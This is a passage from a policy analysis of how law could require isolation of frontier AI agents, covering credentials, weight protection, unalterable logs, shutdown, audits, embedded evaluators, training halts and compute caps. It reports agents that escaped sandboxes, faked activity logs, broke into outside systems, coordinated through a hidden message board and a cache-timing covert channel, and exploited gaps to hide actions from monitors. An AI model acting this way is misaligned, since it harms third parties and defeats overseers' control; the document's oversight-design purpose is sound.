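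This duty reduces realism the most. Agents that write software often need to download packages, and research agents follow links that nobody predicted. A developer can provide a local copy of a software registry or of part of the web, but copies go out of date, and a model may behave differently if it detects that the setting is artificial. The empty starting list and the gateway work well as fixed requirements, but the list's entries depend on the task, so the developer should have to justify each one.

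### Credentials that expire and can be revoked

A key that works for years remains a danger long after an agent finds it. If a key expires after an hour and opens only one service, a leak halfway through that hour exposes that service for 30 minutes.

Expiry is too slow in an emergency, so the developer must also be able to cancel credentials at once. Disconnecting the agent's machine may not be enough, because an autonomous agent can use several tools and connected services. Participants in a NIST workshop in May raised this problem, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. In its report on the workshop, NIST asks for more work on credential revocation and on containment by authorisation, which means withdrawing an agent's permissions wherever it is using them.

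Neither measure helps with credentials that the developer did not issue. For example, OpenAI could not have set an expiry date on the exposed key that its model used in May. The rule should therefore require developers to monitor for an agent's use of any credential they have not issued to it, and to stop the run when this happens.

Short-lived credentials can interrupt long tasks, and if the service that issues them fails, all work that depends on them stops. A statute that fixed their lifetime at one hour would suit some tasks and disrupt others. It would be better to require a result, such as the ability to cancel all of an agent's credentials within ten minutes. Developers can practise this, and regulators can observe them doing it.

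### Protection of model weights

The agencies single out copying the weights and running the model where nobody is monitoring it. Either would put the model beyond the reach of the other duties. Once the weights are on an outside computer, the model can run outside the developer's sandbox, whether an agent copied its own weights there or a thief stole them.

METR (2025) describes the measures that the EU Code expects for unreleased models, including encrypting the weights, limiting unmonitored access by staff and guarding against insiders. These measures will affect the daily work of researchers who study or modify a model's weights, who may now need approval for tasks that once required only copying a file. The cost of the most advanced protection is unclear. *After Mythos*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes a small pilot to test its feasibility and cost.

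The right level of protection depends on who might attack, which is a reason for rules to require a result rather than specific measures. An earlier METR template, apparently based on a draft of the Code, required at least level 3 on a security scale from the research organisation RAND. The final Code lets each developer choose which attackers it intends to resist. A developer could then meet its target by aiming low, so a regulator should set a minimum.

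The Code's security requirement also exempts models that are less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. That exemption makes sense in a rule against theft, since a thief would gain little, but it would be a mistake in a rule about agents, because a fairly weak model can still submit a false tip to the police.

### Logs that the agent cannot alter

OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs during the Hugging Face attack. The remedy is to send each log entry, as the agent acts, to a separate system that the agent has no permission to change. The agencies recommend time-stamped records detailed enough to reconstruct what the agent did, which tools it used and how it reasoned. They also recommend recording actions that the controls rejected, because these can show an agent testing its limits before it gets past them.

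Monitors need the same protection as logs. The agencies advise developers to assume that an agent's output may contain an attack on the monitor that reads it. They also suggest "canaries", decoys placed where no legitimate task would lead an agent, so any contact with one strongly suggests that the agent has left its boundary.

Separate logging should have little effect on speed or realism, because the agent's task stays the same. The main drawbacks are storage and privacy. MeriTalk reports that participants in the NIST workshop described a conflict between keeping prompts and outputs for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. Logs of employees' everyday use raise many more privacy problems than logs from tests with invented data, so the drafter can set different retention periods for the two. The rules should always require keeping logs out of the agent's reach.

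### A way to stop

Detecting an escape is not enough, since OpenAI's September run allegedly continued for two hours after the company noticed the escape. The agencies recommend automatically shutting down the affected run and pausing similar agents. They also recommend that a shutdown policy cover monitors that fail or show signs of tampering, so that a run doesn't continue unmonitored.

False alarms will sometimes trigger automatic stops. If a monitor wrongly flags one run in 1,000, a training process with a million runs will stop 1,000 of them by mistake. That is tolerable if only the flagged run stops, but pausing every similar agent each time could bring training to a standstill. A reasonable rule would stop the flagged run automatically and give a person a few minutes to decide whether to pause similar agents.

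The law should require developers to achieve a result within a set time, since their systems differ too much for one prescribed mechanism. Turning off Mythos 5 would not have removed the malicious package it had published, so the law must also require developers to cancel credentials and ask outside services to take down whatever the agent left there.

### Which models and stages the rule covers

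The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, especially unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. As with reporting, a binding rule could use a compute threshold only to decide which companies it covers, and then apply to all their agents.

It makes sense for most of the duties to start when a model can first run code or send network traffic. A network allowlist would achieve nothing for a model that is still learning to predict text, because it has no tools. Its weights, however, need protection from the start of training.

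The full set of duties can apply to training and testing. They are harder to apply to internal use, because an employee's coding agent has to work on the company's real software and cannot start from an empty environment every time. Limited access, expiring credentials, separate logs and a way to stop the agent still make sense. American, Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies took a similar view in May 2026 in guidance for organisations that use agents. TinyFish, a software company, quotes their advice to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

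The duties should apply whatever the reason for an agent's behaviour. The federal definition of a control incident mostly leaves out agents that an attacker has hijacked, but a closed network protects third parties from those agents just as well. Drafters who use that definition for reporting should not also use it to limit when isolation is required.

### Outside evaluators and cloud providers

The developer should remain responsible for every run of its model. If a rule bound only the company operating the environment, developers could avoid it by hiring someone else to run it. Evaluators such as Irregular should have their own duty for the parts they control, because a rule that bound only developers would leave them out. The contract between developer and evaluator should name the company that controls the network connection.

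Small evaluators may struggle with the cost of the required isolation, and a rule that drove them out would reduce independent testing. They could use a ready-made environment from the developer or a public body, although relying on the developer's equipment would make them less independent. Government testers such as the UK AI Security Institute are usually outside another country's jurisdiction, but the developer can still make equivalent isolation a condition of access to the model.

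Cloud providers own many of the machines and networks, so they can cut a connection even if the developer's own controls have failed. But they generally don't know which customer machines are running agents, and customers would object if providers inspected the machines' contents. It seems better to limit providers' duty to offering closed networks, keeping connection records and disconnecting a machine quickly when the developer or an authorised regulator requests it.

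### Tests that need the internet

Some tests are much less useful offline. For example, a developer can learn little about whether an agent can research an obscure question on the web by testing it on a few hundred saved pages. An outright ban on live access would also shift this testing to ordinary use after release, when more people could get hurt.

An exception could require the developer to record which sites the agent needs, why copies of them would not do, and how long the test will last. Someone outside the testing team should approve it. Access should be read-only unless a site's owner has agreed to more, and someone should watch the test as it runs. Each approval has to cover a whole evaluation, because nobody could approve one by one as many runs as Anthropic had to check in its July review.

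Rules for hacking tests should be much stricter. A model with reduced safeguards and instructions to break into systems should have no route to any system whose owner has not consented. The agencies come close to this when they advise using AI to attack a developer's own controls only if out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems. A statute should protect every outsider's system, because the victims of 2026 included a statistics portal that few people would call critical.

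### One evaluation before and after the rule

Suppose a developer hires an evaluator to run a hacking test 1,000 times on an unreleased model with reduced safeguards. The model has to break into a fictional company and find a hidden piece of text. The details are invented, but the weaknesses resemble those seen in 2026.

| Part of the test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Network | The machines can reach the internet, although the prompt tells the model they can't | No outside connection |
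| Fictional company | Has an ordinary web address that could belong to a real business | Has an address reserved for testing, which works only inside the sandbox |
| Software packages | Come from a public registry | Come from a local copy, and anything the model publishes stays there |
| Environment | Several runs share a server | Each run gets a new, separate environment |
| Credentials | A long-lived key to the evaluator's cloud account is on the machine | A key works for one run and opens only what the test needs |
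| Model weights | Stay on the developer's servers | Unchanged |
| Logs | Stay on the test machine until someone reads them | Go immediately to a separate system, where a monitor reads them |
| Stopping | The evaluator emails the developer | A flagged run stops automatically, and a named person at either company can stop them all |
| Responsibility | Each company assumes the other has closed the network | The contract assigns the network to the evaluator, and the developer confirms it is closed |

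Rebuilding the environments for 1,000 runs at 30 seconds each takes a little over eight hours of machine time, but adds only five minutes to the test if 100 runs go in parallel. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the runs, staff have ten to review. Preparing the local registry would probably take longer than the rebuilding or the review, but the evaluator can reuse it.

Some runs will fail because the registry lacks a package. The developer should add the package and repeat those runs rather than count them as evidence that the model can't hack. The developer will also learn less about how the model handles the variety of the real internet. That loss is acceptable for a hacking test, because the old setup got its realism by putting strangers at risk.

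### What the law already requires

The EU comes closest to a binding rule. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them adequately against cyber threats. Developers can comply by following the Code of Practice or by using other appropriate methods, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The *Overview* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding information and recalling models.

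Under the Code's security commitment, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) reproduces, a developer states which attackers it intends to resist and adopts measures to match throughout the model's life. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists preventing unauthorised network access and protecting unreleased weights among these measures. The stated aim is to prevent theft and unauthorised access or release. A sandbox can serve that aim by keeping a model from copying itself out, but a developer could protect its model well and still fail to keep it out of other organisations' systems, such as a Medicare portal.

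Another weakness is that the report can come too late. The developer must describe its security measures to the EU's AI Office by the time it puts a model on the market, and with the Office's consent it can deliver the full report up to 15 business days later. Tests on an unreleased model may be over by then, and a model that stays internal may never need a report. The Office does get some warning, because the Code requires each report to outline how the developer will build future models over the next six months, including any new safeguards.

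California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights and catastrophic risk from internal use, but it lets them choose the measures. So neither California nor the EU clearly requires the closed network that would have prevented Anthropic's July incidents.

### The bill for a shutdown mechanism

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would make one of the seven duties compulsory. Covered companies would have to be able to stop running a model, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The bill does not require sandboxes, allowlists or limits on credentials.

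Once Homeland Security determined that a covered incident had occurred, it could order a proportionate response, which could be as mild as suspending one account. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself, since the bill gives the government no direct access to its servers. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, so it could afford to defy an order for a while, although the Attorney General could also take it to court.

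The bill's exclusion for testing may be narrower than it looks. Its definition of red-teaming requires "a controlled environment", so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion ends when an agent escapes. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing", which it doesn't define, and it still applies only to technology that a company offers to others. The posted text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Its drafters probably didn't have that breach in mind, which may explain why the bill fits it badly.

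*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) argues that it remains unclear who should trigger a kill switch, what it would turn off and when using it would be justified. This bill answers the first question by naming the Secretary of Homeland Security. It is much vaguer about justification, because a "loss-of-control scenario" includes any goal that the developer or operator did not intend, which, read literally, could cover an ordinary malfunction. The timetable is also odd, because binding rules would be due within 90 days of enactment, but the voluntary standards on how to shut a system down would not be due until 180. TechTarget warns that developers may find a kill switch hard to implement, so they would need those standards before the rules.

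The bill was still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast, although its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wanted it passed before the Congress ends in January. States could act sooner, but the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop them from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That list does not include isolation, so a state sandbox rule might still be allowed, though developers would probably challenge it.

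### Victims and agent identities

The federal practices have drawn criticism for focusing on the companies that run agents. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga, estimates that about half of roughly 30 cases disclosed by four developers reached an outside party. None of those outsiders was training or testing an agent at the time, so they were not the practices' main audience. Mitiga sells its services to organisations like these, but the observation is accurate.

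The agencies did consider the victims. They advise developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those that were not the final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with the victims' security staff. These duties would be valuable if they were compulsory, but the advice is voluntary, so victims depend on the developer's goodwill.

The criticism about identity is stronger. An agent acts on outside services through accounts, tokens and permissions, and the services record which identity took each action. The practice on monitoring lists the model, its supporting software, the host machine and the network, but not the identities agents use or their permissions. The document does refer to a NIST and CISA report on protecting identity tokens, as ExecutiveGov notes. A binding rule should require the developer to give each agent its own identity, separate from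 any employee's, and to record every permission attached to it. Investigators could then compare the agent's logs with the services' records, which the agent did not write.

Those outside records may not last long enough. Organisations typically keep logs for 90 days, according to TechRadar. OpenAI notified Australia about 12 weeks after the Medicare breach, which would have left a week at most to save the evidence. The agencies also make a developer responsible for cancelling only the credentials it controls, so a victim has to cancel its own, and can't until someone tells it which ones the agent took. An isolation rule should make the developer keep its logs for at least a year and give the victim a list of every account and credential the agent accessed. Governments could extend log retention at their own agencies without a new law.

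## Checking that isolation works and deciding when work may restart

Isolation is hard to enforce because outsiders cannot see whether a sandbox inside a private company's computing cluster is closed, and the company's own staff may not know either. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI employees told a security conference in August that the agents behind the Hugging Face breach had used their message board for months without staff knowing.

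What inspectors need to check also keeps changing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing reinforcement learning (RL) environments, the practice tasks in which a model learns by trial and error, faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month, and it flagged more than 10% of those in use because they were misconfigured, were broken or rewarded cheating. An inspector who looked only at network settings would have missed the environments that rewarded cheating, which seem to matter for isolation. When Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, the model tended, in simulations, to break out of its sandbox and attack outside systems.

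One mistake can break isolation. If a developer runs 1,000 environments and each has a one in 1,000 chance of an open connection, the chance that at least one is open is 63%. A second barrier that fails equally rarely, and for unrelated reasons, would cut the chance that any environment is completely open to about 0.1%. In practice, two barriers seldom fail for unrelated reasons, because the same engineer may have set up both in a hurry and an agent that can get past one will try the other. Anthropic admits that it relied largely on a single barrier in the tests behind its July disclosures.

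More capable agents also find holes that earlier ones missed. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI cut most of the connections out of its training systems but kept some for logging, metrics and authentication. Its red-teaming agents then found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* adds that agents escaped from virtual machines (software that imitates a separate computer) and sent each other messages by timing how long a processor's cache took to load data, a channel that no list of permitted addresses would have revealed.

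Anthropic now asks outside testers to have the model under test attack the sandbox before an evaluation begins. This is a sensible check, but a pass only means that one model, given a certain amount of effort, reported no way out. A certificate that a sandbox is secure should therefore name the model that tried to escape from it, and expire when the developer puts a stronger model inside.

### Five ways of checking

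The table runs roughly from the weakest method to the strongest.

| Method | What the checker sees | How often | Who pays | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own statement | What the company publishes | After incidents, or when a law requires an update | Developer | SB 53 requires a published framework; most detail is voluntary |
| Safety case before a run | The company's argument and its supporting evidence | Before each run and after major changes | Developer, plus the regulator's cost of reading it | OpenAI made a proposal in September; no duty in American law |
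| Periodic audit | Records, interviews and the settings on the day | Usually once a year | Developer | Illinois law starts in 2028; the White House accord is voluntary |
| Evaluators inside the company | Code, logs, unreleased models and some staff | Continuously for weeks or months | Depends on the contract | Under way at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Government inspection | Whatever the law lets an inspector demand | Set by law, possibly unannounced | Taxpayers, or developers through a fee | Voluntary pre-release access in the United States |

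### Statements and safety cases

A developer's statement is most useful when it includes something others can check later. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools. If a law had required OpenAI to publish the share of those runs it monitored, outsiders could have seen the gap before July. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how it complies with California and EU law, applies to models it has released and only "in some cases" to models it uses internally.

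Promises about the future are harder to check. OpenAI also said in August that its staff were "expected to pause the activity" if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. Fortune (2026) described this as an automatic pause, which is stronger than what OpenAI wrote. About a month later, the September run allegedly continued for two hours after detection. Nobody outside the company had been able to test the promise beforehand.

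Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, an idea they take from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies it to decisions about developing models as well as deploying them. For a hacking test, the main claim might be that the agent cannot affect any outside system. Supporting claims would be that the connection is closed, that the agent can't open it, and that a monitor would stop the agent in time if it did. Each claim needs evidence, and a reviewer can concentrate on the weakest.

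This would very probably have caught the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, because someone would have had to test the connection to show that it was closed. It might also have prevented the Medicare break-in. OpenAI would have had to explain why an agent with open web access would leave insecure servers alone, and it is hard to see what evidence the company could have offered. The Hugging Face breach is a more difficult case because no argument can rule out an unknown software flaw, but having to prove that separate sandboxes could not communicate might have led someone to discover the message board.

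A model's good behaviour is weak evidence for such a case. Anthropic has since acknowledged that its pre-release auditing gave no warning of misalignment as severe as its incidents revealed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes pausing internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that the usual evaluations had missed. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the barriers would hold if the model behaved badly. The case should also list the changes that would void it, or it will be out of date within days.

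OpenAI's September proposal on safety cases created no obligation, even for OpenAI. In December a developer could still start a training run in the United States without submitting a safety case to anyone.

### Audits and the White House accord

An annual audit is good at finding persistent bad practices but often misses security gaps that last only a day. Anthropic says its security drive in the spring overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all", and that it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. An auditor would probably have exposed this by asking who checked that Irregular's sandboxes were closed, but would have needed luck to notice the agent that spent about an hour inside the Medicare portal.

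Of the three states with a frontier AI law, only Illinois requires an annual independent audit. The requirement starts in 2028, so it will not affect the models that developers train next year.

California considered other ways to organise auditing. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would give certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also take complaints about them. Either bill lapsed if it had not become law by 30 November 2026, when the two-year legislative session ended. A drafter would need to check whether either bill was enacted, and in what form, before relying on it.

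The White House accord is further along, but it is not binding. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that reviews the audits. The text is only one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so most of the content depends on what the six signatories do next.

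Under their timetable, the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so an auditor could arrive before there is a standard to audit against. The commitment on board committees is even weaker, since CNA reports only that the companies "will aim" to have them meet by the end of January. However, the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and it might also investigate a company that falsely claimed to comply.

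### Evaluators inside the company

In September, Anthropic committed to using embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to do the same. Anthropic moved first. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, said that the company had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic is also using SecureBio and Accenture.

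OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and covered four organisations on narrower terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for models that try to undermine their developer's controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site to review OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest RL run, while the research company Goodfire will mainly serve OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

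Critics say this falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replies that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners and the fact that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but concludes that the program does not meet the September commitment. That seems right, because an evaluator who can't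 read what engineers tell each other would have struggled to learn how OpenAI handled its warning signs in May and June.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants embedded evaluation work, but the dates support the argument.

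The best direct evidence comes from a pilot at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August, which The Straits Times reported in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. They also found a way for OpenAI's coding agents to bypass security limits and act with their users' full permissions. Since two people found these flaws in three weeks, a permanent team would probably have found some of the weaknesses that agents exploited earlier in the year.

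It might still have missed the conspiracy itself, because there are an enormous number of records. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face breach handed much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

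### Government inspectors

Federal testing remains voluntary and concentrates on models close to release. President Trump's June executive order asks developers for access to their models about a month before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Even testing 90 days before release would have missed the main incidents of 2026, because the models involved were experimental or still some way from release.

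An inspector with legal powers during training would have a clear advantage over everyone else in the table, because the company couldn't narrow the inspector's questions. An inspector could have demanded the records for May, which OpenAI left out of the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. A surprise visit might also have revealed that a third party's sandbox was open, if the inspector knew how to test it.

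Legal power doesn't give a government that skill, and government testers also make mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. Any law that sends government testers into a developer should hold them to the same isolation rules as the developer. A government may do better to set the scope, choose the evaluators and leave the technical work to specialists than to build a complete inspectorate first.

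### The halts of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some work in 2026, and each decided for itself what to stop and when to resume.

| Halt | What stopped | What changed | Basis for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April, about a month | Changes to RL environments | A new specification and a rebuilt review process | Each flagged environment had to be fixed and certified again |
| OpenAI, from 20 July | The service that ran code during training, and model use that could run code or reach the internet | Stronger isolation and fewer shared services | OpenAI judged each workload separately |
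| Anthropic, from late July | Hacking tests of unreleased models, and higher-risk RL for several weeks | A monitor that blocks escape attempts, and stricter rules for partners | New safeguards in place; some environments still paused on 31 August |
| OpenAI, two weeks, announced 18 August | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Hardened environments and wider monitoring | Most detail unpublished; the largest planned run stayed on hold for smaller trials |
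| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | No live internet, tighter networks and software patches | OpenAI's judgement that offline training was safe enough |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the July shutdown began when OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* gives the dates of the autumn halt, which came after an agent escaped to an outside chatbot.

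Anthropic's April freeze is the most useful example for designing a legal trigger, because the company acted when its checks fell behind and before it knew of any harm to outsiders. A statute could require a halt when the backlog of unvetted environments passes a set limit, when a monitor stops working, or when a developer puts a stronger model in a sandbox that nobody has tested against it. Contact with an outside system that the task did not permit should always trigger a halt.

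The halt also has to be fast. Anthropic's new monitor blocks a suspected escape before the model's command runs, then ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes and then allows staff another 30 minutes to decide. That total of an hour is long, given that the agents in the July breach found a universal way of cheating in less than four hours. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute (the computing used to run models) it covers.

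### What a developer should show before it resumes

A fixed waiting period makes little sense, since two weeks is too long for correcting one wrong setting and may be too short for redesigning a network. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that pacing means giving a lab "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. This works only if someone has written the standards down. Anthropic wrote down its standards when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria, though the public can't judge how demanding those criteria were.

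Replaying past failures is the easiest restart condition for an outsider to verify. Before relying on revised safeguards for an internal model, OpenAI reran a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, according to IT Brief New Zealand. The new controls caught far more of the actions, and OpenAI rated the ones they missed as low in severity. An evaluator could repeat such a test and dispute that rating. A replay covers only known failures, so a developer should also have to let a model at least as capable as the one in training attack the repaired sandbox.

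OpenAI restarted training cautiously in October. Its agents now practise on stored copies of web pages, and several barriers separate them from the outside. The company plans to keep them offline until its safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it has not defined what would meet that standard. It also told the public late. Training restarted on 1 October, and KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported the announcement on 23 October, so nobody outside the company could have objected for the first three weeks.

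The developer shouldn't be the only judge after its agent has entered someone else's system. Anthropic found that its own reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of its monitors' warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. But requiring government approval for every restart would be slow, and OpenAI's autumn halt lasted no more than 11 days. A workable rule would let a developer resume offline work once it had certified the repairs, but require an outside evaluator's approval before any agent reconnected to the internet. The evaluator should have to decide within perhaps ten working days. After minor halts that never affected an outsider, the developer could decide for itself when to restart and keep a record for the next audit.

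### Independence, skills and secrecy

All of this depends on evaluators whom the public can trust, and at present the developers choose them. Mother Jones reports that under the November terms, OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team and can withhold information from Apollo on grounds that include security and intellectual property. Anthropic's criteria bar evaluators from holding shares in the company, and OpenAI's protocols provide for cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. These protections deal with money and future jobs, but they don't stop a company from replacing a critical evaluator with a friendlier one. A law could let the regulator assign evaluators from an approved list and charge the developers.

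There may be few names on the list. METR helped to investigate the Hugging Face breach, took part in the summer pilot, now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, and is due to review Anthropic's incidents. The Carnegie study *Trust but Verify* urges California to strengthen its assessment ecosystem. Its own contributors illustrate the difficulty, since among those who have changed jobs, one is now at Anthropic, one at OpenAI and one at California's Office of Emergency Services.

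But a team the size of Apollo's at each of the accord's six signatories would take only 36 people. Governments could easily pay for that, and large firms such as Accenture can add staff, though they may have fewer people who understand how a model cheats. The main shortage is probably of experienced judgement, which is a reason to start with embedded teams at the few most advanced developers and rely on annual audits for smaller ones.

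Developers also fear that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. In the summer pilot, OpenAI reduced that risk by escorting the researchers and giving them devices that never left its premises. Secrecy about the findings is harder to defend. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact, and the researchers had no right to disclose the redactions on their own. They also had not verified OpenAI's claim that it had fixed the flaws in its production safeguards. Apollo has since secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. A statute could go further by requiring that the regulator receive the full report, that the public version mark every deletion, and that the evaluator return to test the repairs.

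## Setting and enforcing a cap on compute

A regulator can check a compute cap without judging whether a sandbox is closed or whether a developer has been candid. It only has to find out how many operations the developer ran, and large numbers of chips are hard to hide. The difficulty is where to set the cap, because a high one is fairly easy to police but soon becomes ineffective as algorithms improve. Lowering the cap makes it last longer but requires the state to keep track of clusters small enough to fit in an office.

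### Thresholds and caps

Most compute figures in current law are thresholds that trigger duties. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations may pose "systemic risk", and its developer has to evaluate it. California's duties start at 10^26 operations. Developers may exceed either threshold if they meet the resulting duties, whereas a cap forbids training above a set amount of compute.

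Because of this difference, a threshold set too low subjects some harmless models to an unnecessary evaluation, while a cap set too low prevents those models from being built. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) supports using compute to decide which models deserve scrutiny, but opposes using it directly for high-stakes decisions because it is "only a very imperfect proxy for risk". *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, likewise presents compute as an initial filter.

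Supporters of a cap can reply that a filter is useful only if someone can reliably test the models it picks out. This is a fair point, because the usual evaluations missed serious misbehaviour at both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. It weakens the case for waiting until a model exists and then testing it, though it doesn't make compute a better measure of danger.

Some rules fall between a threshold and a cap. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, applies to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. Developers could still train such systems, but they would have to join a federal evaluation program, and nobody could deploy a system without complying. The copy of the bill on Congress.wiki sets a fine of at least $1 million per day.

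### The arithmetic of a training run

The compute used in a training run is the product of four numbers:

**training compute = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × utilisation × seconds**

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice. It is always below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. A modern AI chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second at peak speed. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second and complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A run of 10^24 operations would take 1,000 chips the same time.

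Anyone who knows the number of chips, their rated speed and the length of a training run can estimate its compute, but utilisation, the share of the rated speed that the chips actually achieve, is often uncertain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, take around a week to perform 10^22 operations. That is right if the chips run at their full rated speed of 989 trillion operations per second, but at 40% utilisation they would take about 18 days. A regulator that doesn't know the utilisation should therefore assume full speed, which gives the most compute the developer could have used.

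The law also has to define an operation. Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so a developer could argue that its low-precision operations should count for less. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty counts either the total number of operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

### How better algorithms erode a cap

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. The number of years developers need to recover from a cut in compute is the logarithm of the factor by which compute is cut, divided by the logarithm of the factor by which efficiency improves each year.

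| Cut in permitted compute | Recovery at a threefold yearly gain | Recovery at a sixfold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 100 times | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 1,000 times | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |

The threefold figure is an average of uneven progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of progress at the average rate. The sixfold column shows the effect of AI systems that help with research doubling that rate. A cap could also slow progress, since researchers need compute to test their ideas and some improvements may help only in very large runs. Nobody has tried a cap, so the size of this slowdown is a guess.

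The recovery time understates a cap's effect because developers would have kept advancing without one. Suppose that training compute would otherwise have grown fourfold a year while algorithms improved threefold. After 2.1 years, a developer capped at a tenth of its original compute would have regained the equivalent of that original amount through better algorithms. Without the cap, it would have had the equivalent of about 180 times its original compute.

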